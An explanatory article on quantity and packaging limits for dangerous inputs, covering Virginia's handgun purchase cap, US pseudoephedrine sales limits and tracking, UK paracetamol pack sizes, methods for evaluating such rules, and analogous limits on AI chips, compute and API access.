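# Quantity and packaging limits on dangerous inputs, from precursor chemicals to AI components

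## How limits on quantity work and how people adapt to them

A quantity limit caps how much of a product one party may buy, hold, use or move. Governments and companies set such limits on products that most people use harmlessly but a few could use to do serious harm, such as medicines, farm chemicals, weapons and, in recent years, the computer chips and software behind artificial intelligence. In July 1993, Virginia began limiting each person to one handgun purchase a month from the state's licensed dealers. Legislators wanted to stop traffickers from buying guns there in bulk and taking them to other states, especially in the Northeast.

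The Virginia State Crime Commission's *Study on Virginia's Law on Handgun Purchase Limits* (1996), written for legislators considering repeal, describes the exceptions to the state's cap and the gaps in it. A buyer who wanted several handguns at once could apply to the State Police, pass an enhanced background check and give a lawful reason, such as completing a collector's series. In the first two years, the police received 830 applications and refused 67. A companion law required dealers to report multiple sales in more detail. The cap did not cover private sales or classified advertisements. Virginia repealed the cap in 2012, and a new legislative majority restored it eight years later, according to Ideastream Public Media's *Gun Rights Groups Sue Over Renewed Virginia Handgun Limit Law* (2020).

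### Kinds of rule

Virginia's rule is a cap per period because it counts what one person buys over a month. A cap per purchase restricts only a single sale, so a shop can apply it at the till without knowing what the customer bought before. American law caps both daily and monthly purchases of pseudoephedrine, a cold remedy that people can use to make methamphetamine.

A packaging limit controls the form in which sellers supply a product. Australia's medicines regulator, the Therapeutic Goods Administration (TGA), cut the largest pack of paracetamol that supermarkets may sell from 20 tablets to 16, effective 1 February 2025. It also cut the largest pack that pharmacies may sell without a pharmacist's supervision from 100 tablets to 50. Neither limit restricts the number of packs sold, and the regulator only encourages shops to sell one at a time.

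Packaging rules also commonly limit a chemical's concentration, leaving the weak form on general sale and restricting the strong one. *Association Between Means Restriction of Poison and Method-Specific Suicide Rates* (Lim, Buckley and colleagues, 2021), a review of 62 studies from 26 countries, includes an early case. From 1972, people in England, Wales and Scotland needed an occupational licence to buy a toxic weedkiller in concentrated form, but recorded suicides with that weedkiller still rose over the next five years.

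Thresholds also differ in what happens above them. Some are ceilings, which forbid the activity, and others are triggers, which leave it legal but attach duties. American banks work under a trigger. They must report every cash transaction of more than $10,000 to the government, but the customer may still go ahead with it, according to the bank examiners' manual, FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements* (BSA stands for Bank Secrecy Act). Most legal thresholds on the computation used to build an AI model are also triggers. Handguns in Virginia are subject to both a state ceiling and a federal trigger. Federal law sets no maximum but requires dealers to report multiple sales, as Giffords' *Bulk Gun Purchases* notes.

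### How a limit can reduce harm

Smaller packs reduce the amount of a drug that people keep at home. Australian Pharmacist's *What you need to know about the paracetamol regulation changes* (2025) gives this as the purpose of the Australian rule, which is meant to reduce harm from intentional overdose. Lim and colleagues point out that many suicide attempts are impulsive, and that a person who cannot readily get at one method may be discouraged, delay, or turn to a less lethal one, all of which improve the chance of survival. Pack limits can work without any record of who bought what, but they do little to stop someone who plans for weeks.

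A limit also adds effort, because each further purchase takes another trip, and a trafficker may have to pay someone else to make it. This needs no records either, but it also burdens honest people who use large amounts. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) calls this the Misuse-Use Tradeoff. Nearly every restriction that hinders harmful uses also hinders good ones, so a rule is better when it blocks more of the harm and less of the ordinary use. Virginia's cap did fairly well by that standard, since only 6% of handgun sales in 1990–91 had been multiple purchases and the limit therefore didn't affect most buyers.

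Quantity limits also increase the chance of being caught, because someone who has to buy twenty times gives sellers and police twenty chances to notice something. A shop assistant may remember a face, but detecting purchases across several shops, or beyond what one assistant remembers, requires a record of who bought, how much and when, and an office that compares the records.

Last, a numerical limit gives inspectors a clear line. The TGA told supermarkets that selling a pack of 20 tablets would be illegal from 1 February 2025, and an inspector can check for that just by looking at the shelf. A monthly cap per customer is just as clear, but an inspector needs the customer's purchase history to check it.

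### How buyers and sellers adapt

The simplest response is splitting, which means dividing one large purchase into several that each stay under the limit. A buyer can do this alone, by using different shops or buying on different days, or through other people. The Virginia police were mainly concerned with "strawman" purchases, in which someone with a clean record buys, usually for profit, on behalf of a person whom the law bars from buying.

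Substitution means reaching the same end with something the limit does not cover. It is the standard objection to these limits, and the evidence on it varies by case. Lim and colleagues concluded that restricting a poison generally reduced suicides by that poison without an equivalent shift to other methods, although suicides by other methods rose in some countries in their review.

Manufacturers may also adapt by changing a product so that it falls just under a threshold. Sometimes the regulator wants this, as when a drug company reduces its packs from 20 tablets to 16. In other cases the new product is nearly as dangerous as the old. A clear threshold helps inspectors, but it also lets everyone else see how far they can go. Anderljung and Hazell observe that very precise rules allow people to comply while still doing the harm, and they draw a comparison with tax authorities, which tend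 not to disclose exactly how they detect fraud.

Limits can displace the activity to another place or supplier. After Virginia capped handgun purchases, Georgia reportedly had more multiple purchases and became the leading source of trafficked guns in the Southeast.

People can stockpile before a rule starts, or slowly while it is in force. Australia decided on its smaller packs in May 2023 and gave industry until February 2025 to adjust. That left customers 21 months to buy the old packs, though the regulator asked them not to stockpile at home. Once a rule is in force, a monthly cap hardly restrains a buyer who is willing to build up a supply over many months.

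Critics of the Virginia law also predicted that people who could not buy handguns would steal them. The Virginia State Crime Commission compared Virginia with South Carolina, which had limited handgun purchases since 1976. Handgun thefts followed similar trends in the two states between 1972 and 1991, though only South Carolina had a limit. This is some evidence against the prediction, at least for handguns.

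### The arithmetic of splitting

Suppose a buyer wants a quantity Q and the law allows q per purchase. The buyer then needs Q/q purchases. If each one attracts notice with probability p, independently of the others, it passes unnoticed with probability 1 − p, and all of them pass with that number multiplied by itself Q/q times. The chance that somebody notices at least one purchase is therefore

1 − (1 − p)^(Q/q)

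With Q = 100 units and p = 1%, the results are these:

| Limit per purchase | Purchases needed | Chance of at least one notice |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 1% |
| 50 | 2 | 2% |
| 10 | 10 | about 10% |
| 5 | 20 | about 18% |
| 1 | 100 | about 63% |

So a strict limit can make a weak check fairly strong. The calculation depends on assumptions that often fail, however.

The formula holds p, the chance that a purchase attracts notice, fixed as purchases shrink, but small purchases usually look more ordinary than large ones. If a purchase of ten units attracts notice 1% of the time and a purchase of one unit only 0.1% of the time, the chance of being noticed while buying a hundred units is about 10% under either limit. The tighter limit then adds inconvenience without making detection more likely. The formula also assumes that the purchases are independent, but a buyer who finds one shop where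 nobody ever checks can go back a hundred times at the risk of a single visit.

A notice is also of little use unless someone can connect it with the buyer's other purchases. An assistant who notices a sale of one unit under a limit of one has seen a lawful sale. Aggregation, which means adding up one party's acquisitions across sellers and time, turns a hundred lawful sales into evidence. *Currency Transaction Reporting*, a 2003 ruling by FinCEN, the US Treasury bureau that collects the cash reports, gives an example. A customer hands $7,000 in cash to one agent of a money-transfer firm and, on the same day, $7,000 to another. Neither payment exceeds the $10,000 reporting threshold, and neither agent knows of the other payment. The parent firm knows of both, so it must report $14,000. If the customer had gone to two unrelated firms, neither would have had both records.

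According to the FFIEC, even a single bank combines a day's cash transactions only when it knows that they are by or for the same person, and it should not automatically combine those of separately incorporated businesses just because one person owns them all. American law covers some of the gap with an offence called structuring, which is arranging cash transactions, in any amount and at any number of institutions, to evade the report. Someone who deliberately stays below the threshold for that purpose is therefore still breaking the law, but investigators have to find the pattern and show the purpose.

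Where sellers share a complete register, the formula no longer applies to a single buyer, because the register blocks any purchase that would exceed the cap. The buyer must then wait or recruit others. Under Virginia's rule, one person needs a year to buy twelve handguns, while a group of twelve needs only one purchase each. In the second case, the register shows twelve lawful purchases by people with no visible connection, so police need other evidence to link them, such as a common source of money or a recruit who talks.

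A low reporting threshold also raises costs for banks, which pay to file every report whether or not anyone uses it. GAO's *Currency Transaction Reports* (2024), an audit for the US Congress, counted roughly 167 million reports of cash transactions in the fiscal years 2014 to 2023. Law enforcement agencies accessed about 5.4% of them through the official portal. The Treasury set the $10,000 threshold in 1972 and never adjusted it for inflation. By 2023 the equivalent was about $72,880, and a threshold at that level would have removed at least 90% of the reports in every year since 2014. Criminal investigators at the US tax agency, the IRS, defend the current threshold and say that the reports help them identify patterns and criminal networks. The low access rate doesn't rule this out, because a report that nobody opens this year may help in a later case, and the rate doesn't measure how many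 people were deterred by the prospect of a report.

### Measuring whether a limit worked

Comparing the average level of harm before and after a rule is misleading whenever harm was already rising or falling. If yearly deaths were 100, 95, 90 and 85 before a rule and 80, 75, 70 and 65 after it, the average would drop by 22% even though the rule had no effect on the steady decline of five deaths a year.

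An interrupted time series deals with this by using the earlier trend. Analysts fit a line to the observations from before the rule, extend it past the starting date and measure how far the later observations depart from it. Lopez Bernal, Cummins and Gasparrini (2016), in *Interrupted time series regression for the evaluation of public health interventions*, explain the standard regression. With time after the rule counted from its starting date t₀, it reads

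Y = β₀ + β₁t + β₂X + β₃(t − t₀)X

Here Y is the harm at time t, and X is 0 before the rule and 1 after it. The coefficient β₁ is the trend before the rule, β₂ is any sudden jump when the rule begins, and β₃ is any change in the slope afterwards. For the invented deaths above, β₂ and β₃ are both zero. In the tutorial's real example, Italy's ban on smoking in public places in January 2005, hospital admissions for acute coronary events were 11% lower after the ban than expected from the earlier trend. Researchers should decide in advance whether they expect a jump or a change of slope, because choosing after seeing the data makes it easier to mistake chance for an effect.

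*Regression based quasi-experimental approach when randomisation is not an option* (Kontopantelis, Doran and colleagues, 2015) rates the design as arguably the next best thing to a randomised trial. The design's main weakness is that something else may change at the same time as the rule. In 1967 Australia cut the maximum supply of barbiturates, a class of sedatives, to 25 tablets, and Brisbane made its household gas less poisonous the same year, so a drop in the city's total suicides after 1967 could come from either measure. Lopez Bernal and colleagues suggest adding a comparison group that the rule did not affect, or watching what happens when a government withdraws the rule.

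Difference-in-differences builds the comparison group into the calculation. Analysts take the change in the place with the rule and subtract the change over the same period in a place without it:

effect = (after − before, with the rule) − (after − before, without the rule)

The result is sound if the two places would have followed parallel trends without the rule and the rule in one place did not affect the other.

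Virginia's experience shows how much the second condition matters. In *Evaluating the Impact of Virginia's One-Gun-a-Month Law*, Weil and Knox (1995) used 17,082 guns that federal agents had traced to the Southeast. They compared the odds that a gun came from a dealer in Virginia rather than in another southeastern state, for guns bought before and after the law. This is close to a difference-in-differences design, with ratios instead of subtractions. Guns bought after the law had less time to turn up in an investigation, but that was equally true of guns from Georgia. Among guns recovered in the Northeast, Virginia's share fell from 35% to 16%, so the odds fell by about two thirds.

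If 35 of every 100 such guns came from Virginia and traffickers moved 19 of those purchases to Georgia, Virginia's share would drop to 16% and the odds would fall by the same two thirds, but 100 guns would still reach the Northeast. In the study, this would look the same as a real reduction. The Center to Prevent Handgun Violence, the advocacy group where Weil worked, accepted that the law did not necessarily reduce the number of guns used in crime and that criminal buyers had probably gone elsewhere.

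Paul Blackman, a researcher at the National Rifle Association, criticized the trace data. He told the Virginia State Crime Commission that federal agents choose which guns to trace, and claimed that they had shifted their attention away from Virginia after the law passed. He also pointed to other recent changes, such as new background checks, but gave no figures. After the law was repealed in 2012, NRA-ILA (2017), the association's lobbying arm, argued that the number of guns recovered in New York and traced to Virginia should have increased dramatically if the law had worked, and that it did not. But if traces are too selective to show that the law worked, they also can't show that its repeal was harmless. The 1995 result remains decent evidence that traffickers bought fewer guns in Virginia, but it provides little evidence about shootings.

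A fall in the misuse of one input does not show that total harm fell, so total harm must be measured separately. Lim and colleagues collected figures that allow this in two cases. Between 1966 and 1970, around the time of the barbiturate limit, Australia's rate of drug-related suicide fell from 10.1 to 7.3 per 100,000 people and its overall suicide rate fell from 15.2 to 12.4. The difference, which is the rate by all other methods, stayed at about 5.1, so there is no sign of substitution. The Netherlands made its household gas less poisonous from 1963. Suicides by gas fell from 14.0 per million people in 1962 to 0.4 in 1973, but the overall rate rose from about 66 to 86. Substitution alone cannot account for this rise, because suicides by other methods rose by about 34 per million while those by gas fell by less than 14. Some other trend also raised the rate, and it may well conceal some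 substitution.

### The inputs to artificial intelligence

Limits of the same kinds now apply to AI. An AI model, such as the one behind a chatbot, consists mainly of a very large collection of numbers called weights. Developers set the weights through training, in which a program processes enormous amounts of text or other data and repeatedly adjusts the weights to improve the model's outputs. Training requires specialised chips, often thousands of them working together. People in the field measure the computation in floating-point operations (FLOP), such as a single multiplication, and call the total for a model its training compute.

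Sellers can count chips much as dealers count handguns, because chips are physical goods. Training compute measures work done, so someone has to calculate or report it. Neither is a sure guide to danger. Anderljung and Hazell describe a demonstration in which two researchers used a drug-discovery model to predict poisons. Running on a 2015 laptop, the model listed more than 40,000 toxic molecules after a few hours. No plausible limit on chips or compute would have applied to it. Making any of those molecules would still have required chemicals, and governments already restrict many of the precursors, the substances from which a dangerous product is made.

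Running a trained model to produce answers, called inference, also uses chips, but a single answer takes a tiny fraction of the computation needed for training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and suitable hardware and software can run the model. Some developers publish the weights for anyone to download, and these models are called open-weight. People who download the weights can also remove the safeguards. In early versions of the image generator Stable Diffusion, removing a few lines of code disabled the safety filter.

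Other developers keep the weights on their own computers and let customers send requests through an interface called an API. The provider can log each request, refuse it, or impose a rate limit, which caps how much one account may send or receive in a given time. Logging makes it easy to add up one account's use. Linking several accounts that belong to one customer is harder, and a provider ordinarily cannot see what that customer asks of competing providers.

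## Purchase limits on pseudoephedrine in the United States

Pseudoephedrine is a decongestant in many cold and allergy medicines and the main precursor that small American laboratories use to make methamphetamine, an addictive stimulant. In *Are Supply-Side Drug Control Efforts Effective?*, Dobkin, Nicosia and Weinberg (2013) explain why pseudoephedrine is better suited to a purchase limit than the other ingredients are. Making it requires a large, complex industrial process, so illegal producers have to divert it from legal trade. The other ingredients have many substitutes and many ordinary uses, so producers could easily avoid a limit on any one of them.

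Congress regulated bulk pseudoephedrine powder in 1988 but not tablets. In 1993 it regulated tablets of ephedrine, a related chemical that methamphetamine producers can use instead. Laws passed in 1996 and 2000 regulated sales of pseudoephedrine medicines above a threshold but exempted blister packs. After each law, producers switched to a source the law did not cover, and eventually they used ordinary packets of cold tablets.

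### State laws and the 2005 Act

In 2004 Oklahoma became the first state to control sales of pseudoephedrine in shops. Dobkin and colleagues count 35 states that passed such laws between 2004 and 2006. All 35 capped the amount a customer could buy and required shops to keep the medicines behind the counter or in a locked cabinet. Most also required proof of identity, and 24 required a logbook of sales. The usual cap was 3.6 grams a day and 9 grams in 30 days.

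Congress applied the same figures nationally in the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005, which became law in March 2006. According to the Drug Enforcement Administration's *General Information Regarding the Combat Methamphetamine Epidemic Act of 2005* (2006), the daily limit equals 146 tablets of 30 mg. The 30-day limit equals 366 tablets, or about twelve a day, so an ordinary person with a cold is unlikely to reach it. Mail-order companies may sell a customer no more than 7.5 grams in 30 days and must confirm the customer's identity before shipping.

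Under the Act, a shop may not sell a customer more than 3.6 grams a day, which prevents a single bulk purchase. The 30-day limit restrains repeat buyers and applies to the customer, who commits an offence by knowingly buying more than 9 grams in that period. This division makes sense where each shop keeps its own records, because the shop cannot know what a customer has bought elsewhere.

The Act also requires shops to keep the medicines out of customers' reach, which deters theft as a way around the sales limits. To make repeated purchases visible, customers must show photo identification, write their name, address and the time in a logbook, and sign it. The shop records the product and quantity and keeps the entry for at least two years. A false entry can bring a fine of up to $250,000 and five years in prison. Buying a single package with no more than 60 mg of pseudoephedrine requires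 no logbook entry.

The Act also requires tablets and gel capsules to come in blister packs of two. The reason is less obvious, since Congress had exempted blister packs from its two previous laws. Congress probably wanted the packs to be a nuisance for anyone using large quantities, since someone with 300 tablets has to press out every one, while a patient who takes two will hardly notice.

### Fewer laboratories, then more

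GAO's *Drug Control* (2013), a report by the audit office of the US Congress, tracks what happened next using police reports to a DEA database. Each "incident" is the seizure of a laboratory, a dumpsite, chemicals or glassware. Police reported 24,155 incidents in 2004, the highest number on record, and 6,951 in 2007, a fall of 71%. Federal, state and local officials attributed the fall mostly to the sales restrictions. By 2010, however, incidents had more than doubled from the 2007 level, to 15,314.

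The laws caused part of the initial fall. Dobkin and colleagues estimated the laws' effect by using the fact that states adopted them in different months. Their difference-in-differences study compares states that had just adopted a law with states that had not yet done so. It covers January 2002 to March 2008 and adjusts for nationwide changes in each month and for each state's own trend. The laws reduced the number of laboratories that police discovered by 36%, or about five a month per state, from an average of about fourteen. The national decline had begun before most of the laws took effect, so they cannot account for all of it.

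The number of laboratories police discover can change differently from the number that exist, because the share police find can also change. Some police forces visited people whose names kept appearing in the new logbooks, which may have raised that share. Dobkin and colleagues give the example of a law that halves the number of laboratories but makes each remaining one 10% more likely to be found. The number discovered then falls to 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55 of its old level, a drop of 45%, although the true drop is 50%. If the logbooks did help police in this way, 36% underestimates the true drop.

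GAO attributes the later rise mainly to two adaptations. The first was splitting purchases across people, which police call "smurfing". An organiser recruits people who each buy the legal maximum, often at several shops, and combines their purchases. Some groups were a user's friends and relatives. Others were businesses that recruited students, elderly people or homeless people and sold the tablets through brokers. A box that cost $7 or less in a shop could fetch $30 to $100, so organisers could afford to pay their recruits. Some brokers sold the tablets to Mexican trafficking organisations that ran very large laboratories in California.

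The second adaptation was a simpler production method that began to spread in 2007. It yielded less of the drug, but it was quicker and needed less equipment and less pseudoephedrine, so users could make their own supply. Between 2008 and 2011, more than 87% of the seized laboratories with a recorded capacity could make less than two ounces at a time. A purchase cap hinders producers much less when they need only roughly as much of an input as one person, or a few friends, may lawfully buy.

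### Tracking sales across shops

Paper logbooks did not connect one shop's sales with another's. Some states therefore added electronic tracking, in which shops report each sale to a central database. Most of these systems check the customer's earlier purchases at the till and block a sale that would exceed the limit. By December 2012, 19 states had a blocking system, and 17 of them used the National Precursor Log Exchange (NPLEx), which also links sales across state lines. Manufacturers of pseudoephedrine medicines pay for NPLEx.

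In 2011, with 11 states connected, NPLEx recorded about 15.5 million purchases and 435,000 blocked sales, or one block for every 36 completed purchases. The blocked sales totaled more than 1.1 million grams. These figures show that the system enforced the limit on individuals, but not how much methamphetamine it prevented. Some blocked customers were too young, and others may have come back later or sent a friend.

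Tracking is much weaker against groups, as in the example of the twelve handgun buyers. False identity papers weaken it further. In 2012, police in Tennessee found at least eight people who had used more than 70 false identities over nine months to obtain over 664 grams. The system blocked only one of their purchases. Eight people buying 9 grams a month under their own names could have obtained 648 grams over the same nine months, so the buyers probably used false papers at least as much to hide who they were as to get around the limit. Customers with several accounts pose the same problem for AI providers.

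Police also lose some information when a system blocks sales. Indiana and Tennessee previously used systems that recorded excessive sales but let them go through. The buyer had then committed an offence, which gave police grounds for an arrest or a search warrant. After both states moved to NPLEx, officers told GAO that these buyers were harder to identify because the system stopped them before they broke the law. Other officers found NPLEx useful. A Tennessee task force set an alert on one known suspect, received an email when he bought pseudoephedrine, and established that he had sold it to a producer in Mississippi.

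The table gives GAO's counts of incidents for the three states that had tracked sales longest, the two that required prescriptions, and some neighbours.

| State and rule | 2004 | 2006 | 2007 | 2010 | 2011 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oklahoma (tracking from 2006) | 914 | 223 | 114 | 880 | 1,006 |
| Tennessee (tracking from 2006) | 2,369 | 903 | 603 | 2,153 | 2,326 |
| Kentucky (tracking from June 2008) | 622 | 336 | 310 | 1,359 | 1,758 |
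| Oregon (prescription from July 2006) | 632 | 67 | 43 | 21 | 11 |
| Washington (tracking from October 2011) | 962 | 337 | 240 | 46 | 33 |
| Mississippi (prescription from July 2010) | 561 | 299 | 182 | 937 | 321 |
| Alabama (tracking from January 2011) | 803 | 273 | 249 | 719 | 293 |
| Louisiana (tracking from June 2010) | 178 | 28 | 54 | 218 | 70 |
| United States | 24,155 | 9,426 | 6,951 | 15,314 | 13,530 |

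Laboratory incidents rose steeply in the three states that adopted tracking early, and GAO concluded that tracking had not reduced them. This describes the totals correctly, but tracking may still have had an effect, because incidents were rising nationally and might have risen further in these states without it. Police also used the tracking records to find laboratories, which would raise the count. GAO estimated what would have happened in Oregon without its prescription rule, but it made no similar estimate for the tracking states.

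### Prescription-only sale

Oregon required a prescription for pseudoephedrine from July 2006 and Mississippi from July 2010. By the end of 2012, 63 cities and counties in Missouri had similar rules. These laws relied on the doctor's judgement and on each patient having to give a medical reason, and set no maximum on what a doctor could prescribe. Someone recruited to buy pseudoephedrine from ten shops for an organiser would have needed a prescription first.

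GAO estimated the effect of Oregon's prescription rule by comparing Oregon with a group of other states, using a difference-in-differences model of laboratory seizures per 100,000 people. It treated 2002–2006 as the period before the rule and 2007–2010 as the period after. GAO estimated that the rule reduced the seizure rate by 98.7%, or by 97.4% after adjusting for factors such as policing, drug arrests, region and distance from Mexico. For small laboratories alone, the estimated reduction was 98.5% before adjustment and 97.0% after. All four estimates were statistically significant. GAO cautioned that Oregon's rate was already low and falling before the rule.

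The main objection is that laboratory incidents also fell sharply in neighbouring states that did not require prescriptions. Between 2005 and 2011, they fell by 94% in Washington and 76% in California, compared with 95% in Oregon (from 232 to 11).

The state counts allow a rough check. Oregon averaged 426 incidents a year in 2002–2006 and 32 in 2007–2010, a fall of 92%. Washington's average fell from 859 to 121, or 86%. If Oregon had matched Washington's proportional fall, it would have had about 60 incidents a year, so this comparison suggests a reduction of about 46%. But the result depends on the starting point. From 2006 to 2010, incidents fell by 69% in Oregon and 86% in Washington, which suggests no benefit.

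Part of the gap between 46% and 97% may come from the choice of comparison states. The South and Midwest had a large rebound after 2007, but the West did not. If the model compares Oregon with states that had the rebound, its estimate of the prescription rule's effect may include a change that happened across the West. GAO's adjusted model included region only as a fixed difference, which accounts for the West having more or fewer laboratories throughout the period but not for a different trend there.

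GAO ran a second test that supports its conclusion. It built a "synthetic" Oregon, a weighted average of other states chosen to resemble Oregon before the rule, and then did the same for Washington, Idaho and Nevada as if they had adopted the rule. Of the four states, only Oregon showed the reduction. But the synthetic Oregon had matched the real one poorly before the rule, so GAO used the test to judge only the direction of the effect, not its size. GAO also acknowledged that its result contradicted two 2012 studies, by James Cunningham and colleagues and by Christopher Stomberg and Arun Sharma. It attributed the disagreement to different methods and to its newer data, since the DEA had added more than 30,000 incidents to the database during 2012.

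Laboratory incidents in Mississippi fell by 66% between 2010 and 2011, but they also fell by 59% in Alabama, 63% in Arkansas and 68% in Louisiana. One likely reason is that the DEA ran out of funds for cleaning up laboratories from February to October 2011, which gave local police less reason to report them. Arkansas also tightened its law that year. In Tennessee, Mississippi's other neighbour, incidents rose by 8%. Southeastern Missouri, where most of the state's local prescription rules applied, provides a somewhat better comparison. Incidents there fell by nearly half in 2011, while they rose by nearly 7% in the state as a whole. However, the places with these rules had chosen to adopt them and may have differed from the rest of Missouri in other ways.

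Investigators' findings about the remaining laboratories are more convincing than the totals. Whenever investigators in Oregon could trace the pseudoephedrine, it had come from a neighbouring state, mostly Washington. Officials in Oregon and Mississippi knew of no laboratory that had obtained it through a forged or improper prescription. The rule therefore seems to have cut off the local supply almost completely, though nobody can say with much confidence how many laboratories that prevented.

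Some buyers crossed state lines. People with Oregon identification made more than 30,000 purchases in neighbouring states between October 2011 and August 2012. Holders of Mississippi identification made over 172,000 in Alabama, Louisiana and Tennessee after those states joined NPLEx. Some of these purchases were surely to treat colds, but Mississippi's neighbours began to restrict sales to out-of-state buyers. Arkansas required a prescription from anyone without an Arkansas or military identity card, and Alabama required one from residents of prescription-only states.

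### Price, purity and use

Reducing the number of methamphetamine laboratories is worthwhile even if drug use does not fall, because the laboratories catch fire, poison children and leave toxic waste behind. If the state laws had also made methamphetamine scarcer, the drug should have become more expensive or less pure, and fewer people should have tested positive for it.

Dobkin and colleagues looked for each of these effects using the same comparison of states and found none. They took price and purity data from the DEA's records of undercover purchases. The average price before the laws was $49 a gram. The estimated change ranged from a fall of $1.83 to a rise of $2.89, depending on the model, and none of the estimates was statistically significant. If anything, purity rose slightly.

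The researchers measured methamphetamine use through drug tests because national surveys were too small to give monthly figures for each state. The share of workers who tested positive at a large testing company did not change, with a margin of error of less than 10% of the earlier rate. But those data ended in April 2006, before many of the later laws had been in force for long. Hospital records, which ran to the end of 2007, also showed no significant change, but the estimates were less precise. Arrests for selling or possessing the class of drugs that includes methamphetamine did not fall either.

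A urine test detects methamphetamine for three to five days, and halving the dose shortens that period by only 9 to 12 hours. Drug tests would therefore detect people quitting or using much less often, but not people taking somewhat less each time. Still, a serious shortage would probably have raised the price, which did not change.

A larger disruption did have an effect. In *The War on Drugs* (2009), Carlos Dobkin and Nancy Nicosia studied a sudden, unexpected drop in the supply of a precursor in the mid-1990s. According to the summary in Dobkin and colleagues, the price of methamphetamine temporarily rose, its purity fell, and harm from the drug declined substantially before these effects faded. The study relied largely on changes over time, which makes it hard to tell how long such an effect lasts when other things in the market are also changing. By contrast, the state limits on retail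 sales reduced local production capacity by an estimated 26%, and local laboratories were only one source of the drug.

### Production in Mexico

The other main source was Mexico. According to an estimate cited by Dobkin and colleagues, large laboratories, mostly Mexican, supplied 80% of American methamphetamine some years before the state laws. Their share fell to 65% just before the laws began and then returned to 80%. Between 2004 and 2006, the amount seized at the southwestern border rose by 19%, and the number of laboratories seized in Mexico rose by 35%. Seizures depend on police effort as well as on traffic, and the timing alone does not prove that the laws caused the shift. However, if Mexican supply replaced local production, that would explain why local laboratories closed while price and use stayed the same.

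Oregon fits this account. The state had 11 laboratory incidents in 2011, but regional drug police still described methamphetamine as widely available and a serious threat, because traffickers brought in the finished drug.

Mexican organisations remain a major supplier of methamphetamine and the synthetic opioid fentanyl, according to GAO's *Illicit Synthetic Drugs* (December 2025). They make both drugs in hidden laboratories in Mexico and smuggle them across the border. Most of the precursors come from Chinese chemical companies, with India as a secondary source, and large shipments arrive through Mexican seaports. American purchase limits on cold tablets do not apply to any part of this trade.

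Governments have restricted precursors further up the supply chain too, and producers have again switched to other inputs. The DEA told GAO that the Mexican organisations had recently moved from methods that depend on heavily restricted precursors to methods that use more easily obtained chemicals. Small American producers had rarely done this. Of the laboratories that police seized in the United States between 2008 and 2011, only 26, or 0.05%, used a method that required no pseudoephedrine. Small producers evidently found it easier to find more people to buy tablets than to change the process, while a large organisation with its own suppliers has more choice.

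### The cost to patients

Under the ordinary sales limits, most patients spent a little more time at the counter, and shops had to train staff, keep records and find secure storage. Dobkin and colleagues noted in 2013 that nobody had fully measured this burden. Prescription-only sale was much harder on patients, who might have to take time off, travel to a doctor and pay for the appointment. People without insurance would pay the most. Some patients could get a prescription by telephone, which was cheaper.

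Mississippi's sales suggest that many people stopped buying the medicine. Pharmacies and shops sold or dispensed about 749,000 units of pseudoephedrine products in 2009, before the rule, and about 191,000 in 2011. These figures exclude over-the-counter sales at Walmart, which did not share its data. The drop of roughly three quarters includes medicine that had gone to illegal laboratories, purchases that moved to other states, and purchases that patients no longer made because they went without or used something else. GAO could not say how large each part was.

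Manufacturers had substituted the decongestant phenylephrine in many products because nobody can make methamphetamine from it. Sales of phenylephrine products in Mississippi fell by 4% between 2009 and 2011, even though one would expect many patients to have switched to them. This may mean that much of the missing pseudoephedrine had never gone to people with colds, or that patients did not think phenylephrine worked. Manufacturers had also recalled several phenylephrine products, which complicates the comparison.

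The Consumer Healthcare Products Association, which represents the manufacturers, argued that phenylephrine could not fully replace pseudoephedrine. Phenylephrine lasts only about four hours, whereas pseudoephedrine comes in 12-hour and 24-hour forms, and many customers find it works better for them. The industry also warned that requiring prescriptions would add work for doctors and pharmacists. It favoured electronic tracking, which kept the medicine available without a prescription within the existing limits. The manufacturers had a commercial interest in that outcome, as Mississippi's sales figures show, but their point about inconvenience to honest customers is still valid.

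The extra work for doctors seems to have been modest. A 2011 study that the association itself commissioned found no significant growth in doctor visits in Oregon, because patients could ask for prescriptions by telephone or fax. Pharmacy regulators in both states received few or no complaints. This is weak evidence that patients were satisfied, since people who give up on getting a cold remedy rarely complain to a regulator. Neither state had surveyed patients.

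Laboratories also impose large costs, often on people who had no part in them. Tennessee removed 1,625 children from homes with laboratories between 2007 and 2011 and spent about $70 million on their foster care. Cleaning up an ordinary laboratory cost $2,500 to $10,000, not including repairs to the building. Oregon's cleanup costs fell from about $580,000 in 2005 to $43,000 in 2011, though some of that drop would probably have happened without the prescription rule, because laboratories were also disappearing in Washington. Oregon physicians' associations told GAO that, for their members, the benefit of having fewer laboratories outweighed the inconvenience of writing prescriptions.

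## Smaller paracetamol packs in the United Kingdom

Paracetamol, which Americans call acetaminophen, is a common painkiller that is safe at the recommended dose, but an overdose can cause fatal liver damage. In the 1990s, overdoses killed 200 to 250 people a year in the United Kingdom, according to *Paracetamol Self-Poisoning*, the University of Oxford's account of the research behind Britain's limit on pack sizes.

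From 16 September 1998, pharmacies could sell paracetamol over the counter in packs of up to 32 tablets, and other shops in packs of up to 16. *UK legislation on analgesic packs* (Hawton, Simkin and colleagues, 2004) reports that pharmacies previously had no limit and other shops had a limit of 24, though the University of Oxford gives the earlier limits as 100 and 32. The same limits were applied to aspirin so that people would not switch to it, but not to ibuprofen, the other common painkiller.

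The limits on how much a customer could buy at once were looser than those on pack size. Morgan, Griffiths and Majeed (2007), in *Interrupted Time-Series Analysis of Regulations to Reduce Paracetamol (Acetaminophen) Poisoning*, describe a legal maximum of 100 tablets per purchase without a prescription and a voluntary agreement with manufacturers and retailers to sell no more than 32. Nobody recorded purchases, so a customer could buy more at a second shop.

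### Why a smaller pack might help

The case for the rule came largely from interviews that Keith Hawton's group at Oxford held with 80 patients who had taken paracetamol overdoses in 1992–93. Most had acted on impulse, six in ten had used tablets already in the house, and the main reason they gave for choosing paracetamol was that it was available. The group also found that a smaller share of paracetamol overdoses were fatal in France, where packs were smaller. Hawton then sat on the official review that recommended the limits, and his group later produced the main studies of whether they worked.

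Regulators expected people to buy paracetamol more often once packs were smaller, but to keep less of it at home. A family that uses its tablets steadily and buys a new pack when the old one runs out has, on average, half a pack at home. Switching from packs of 24 to packs of 16 therefore reduces its average stock from 12 tablets to 8, even if it takes as many tablets a year as before. The sales figures roughly fit this pattern. Between 1996–97 and 1998–99, the average pack shrank from 35 tablets to 24, but total sales did not fall, and by 2001–02 they had risen from 520 million tablets a year to 580 million.

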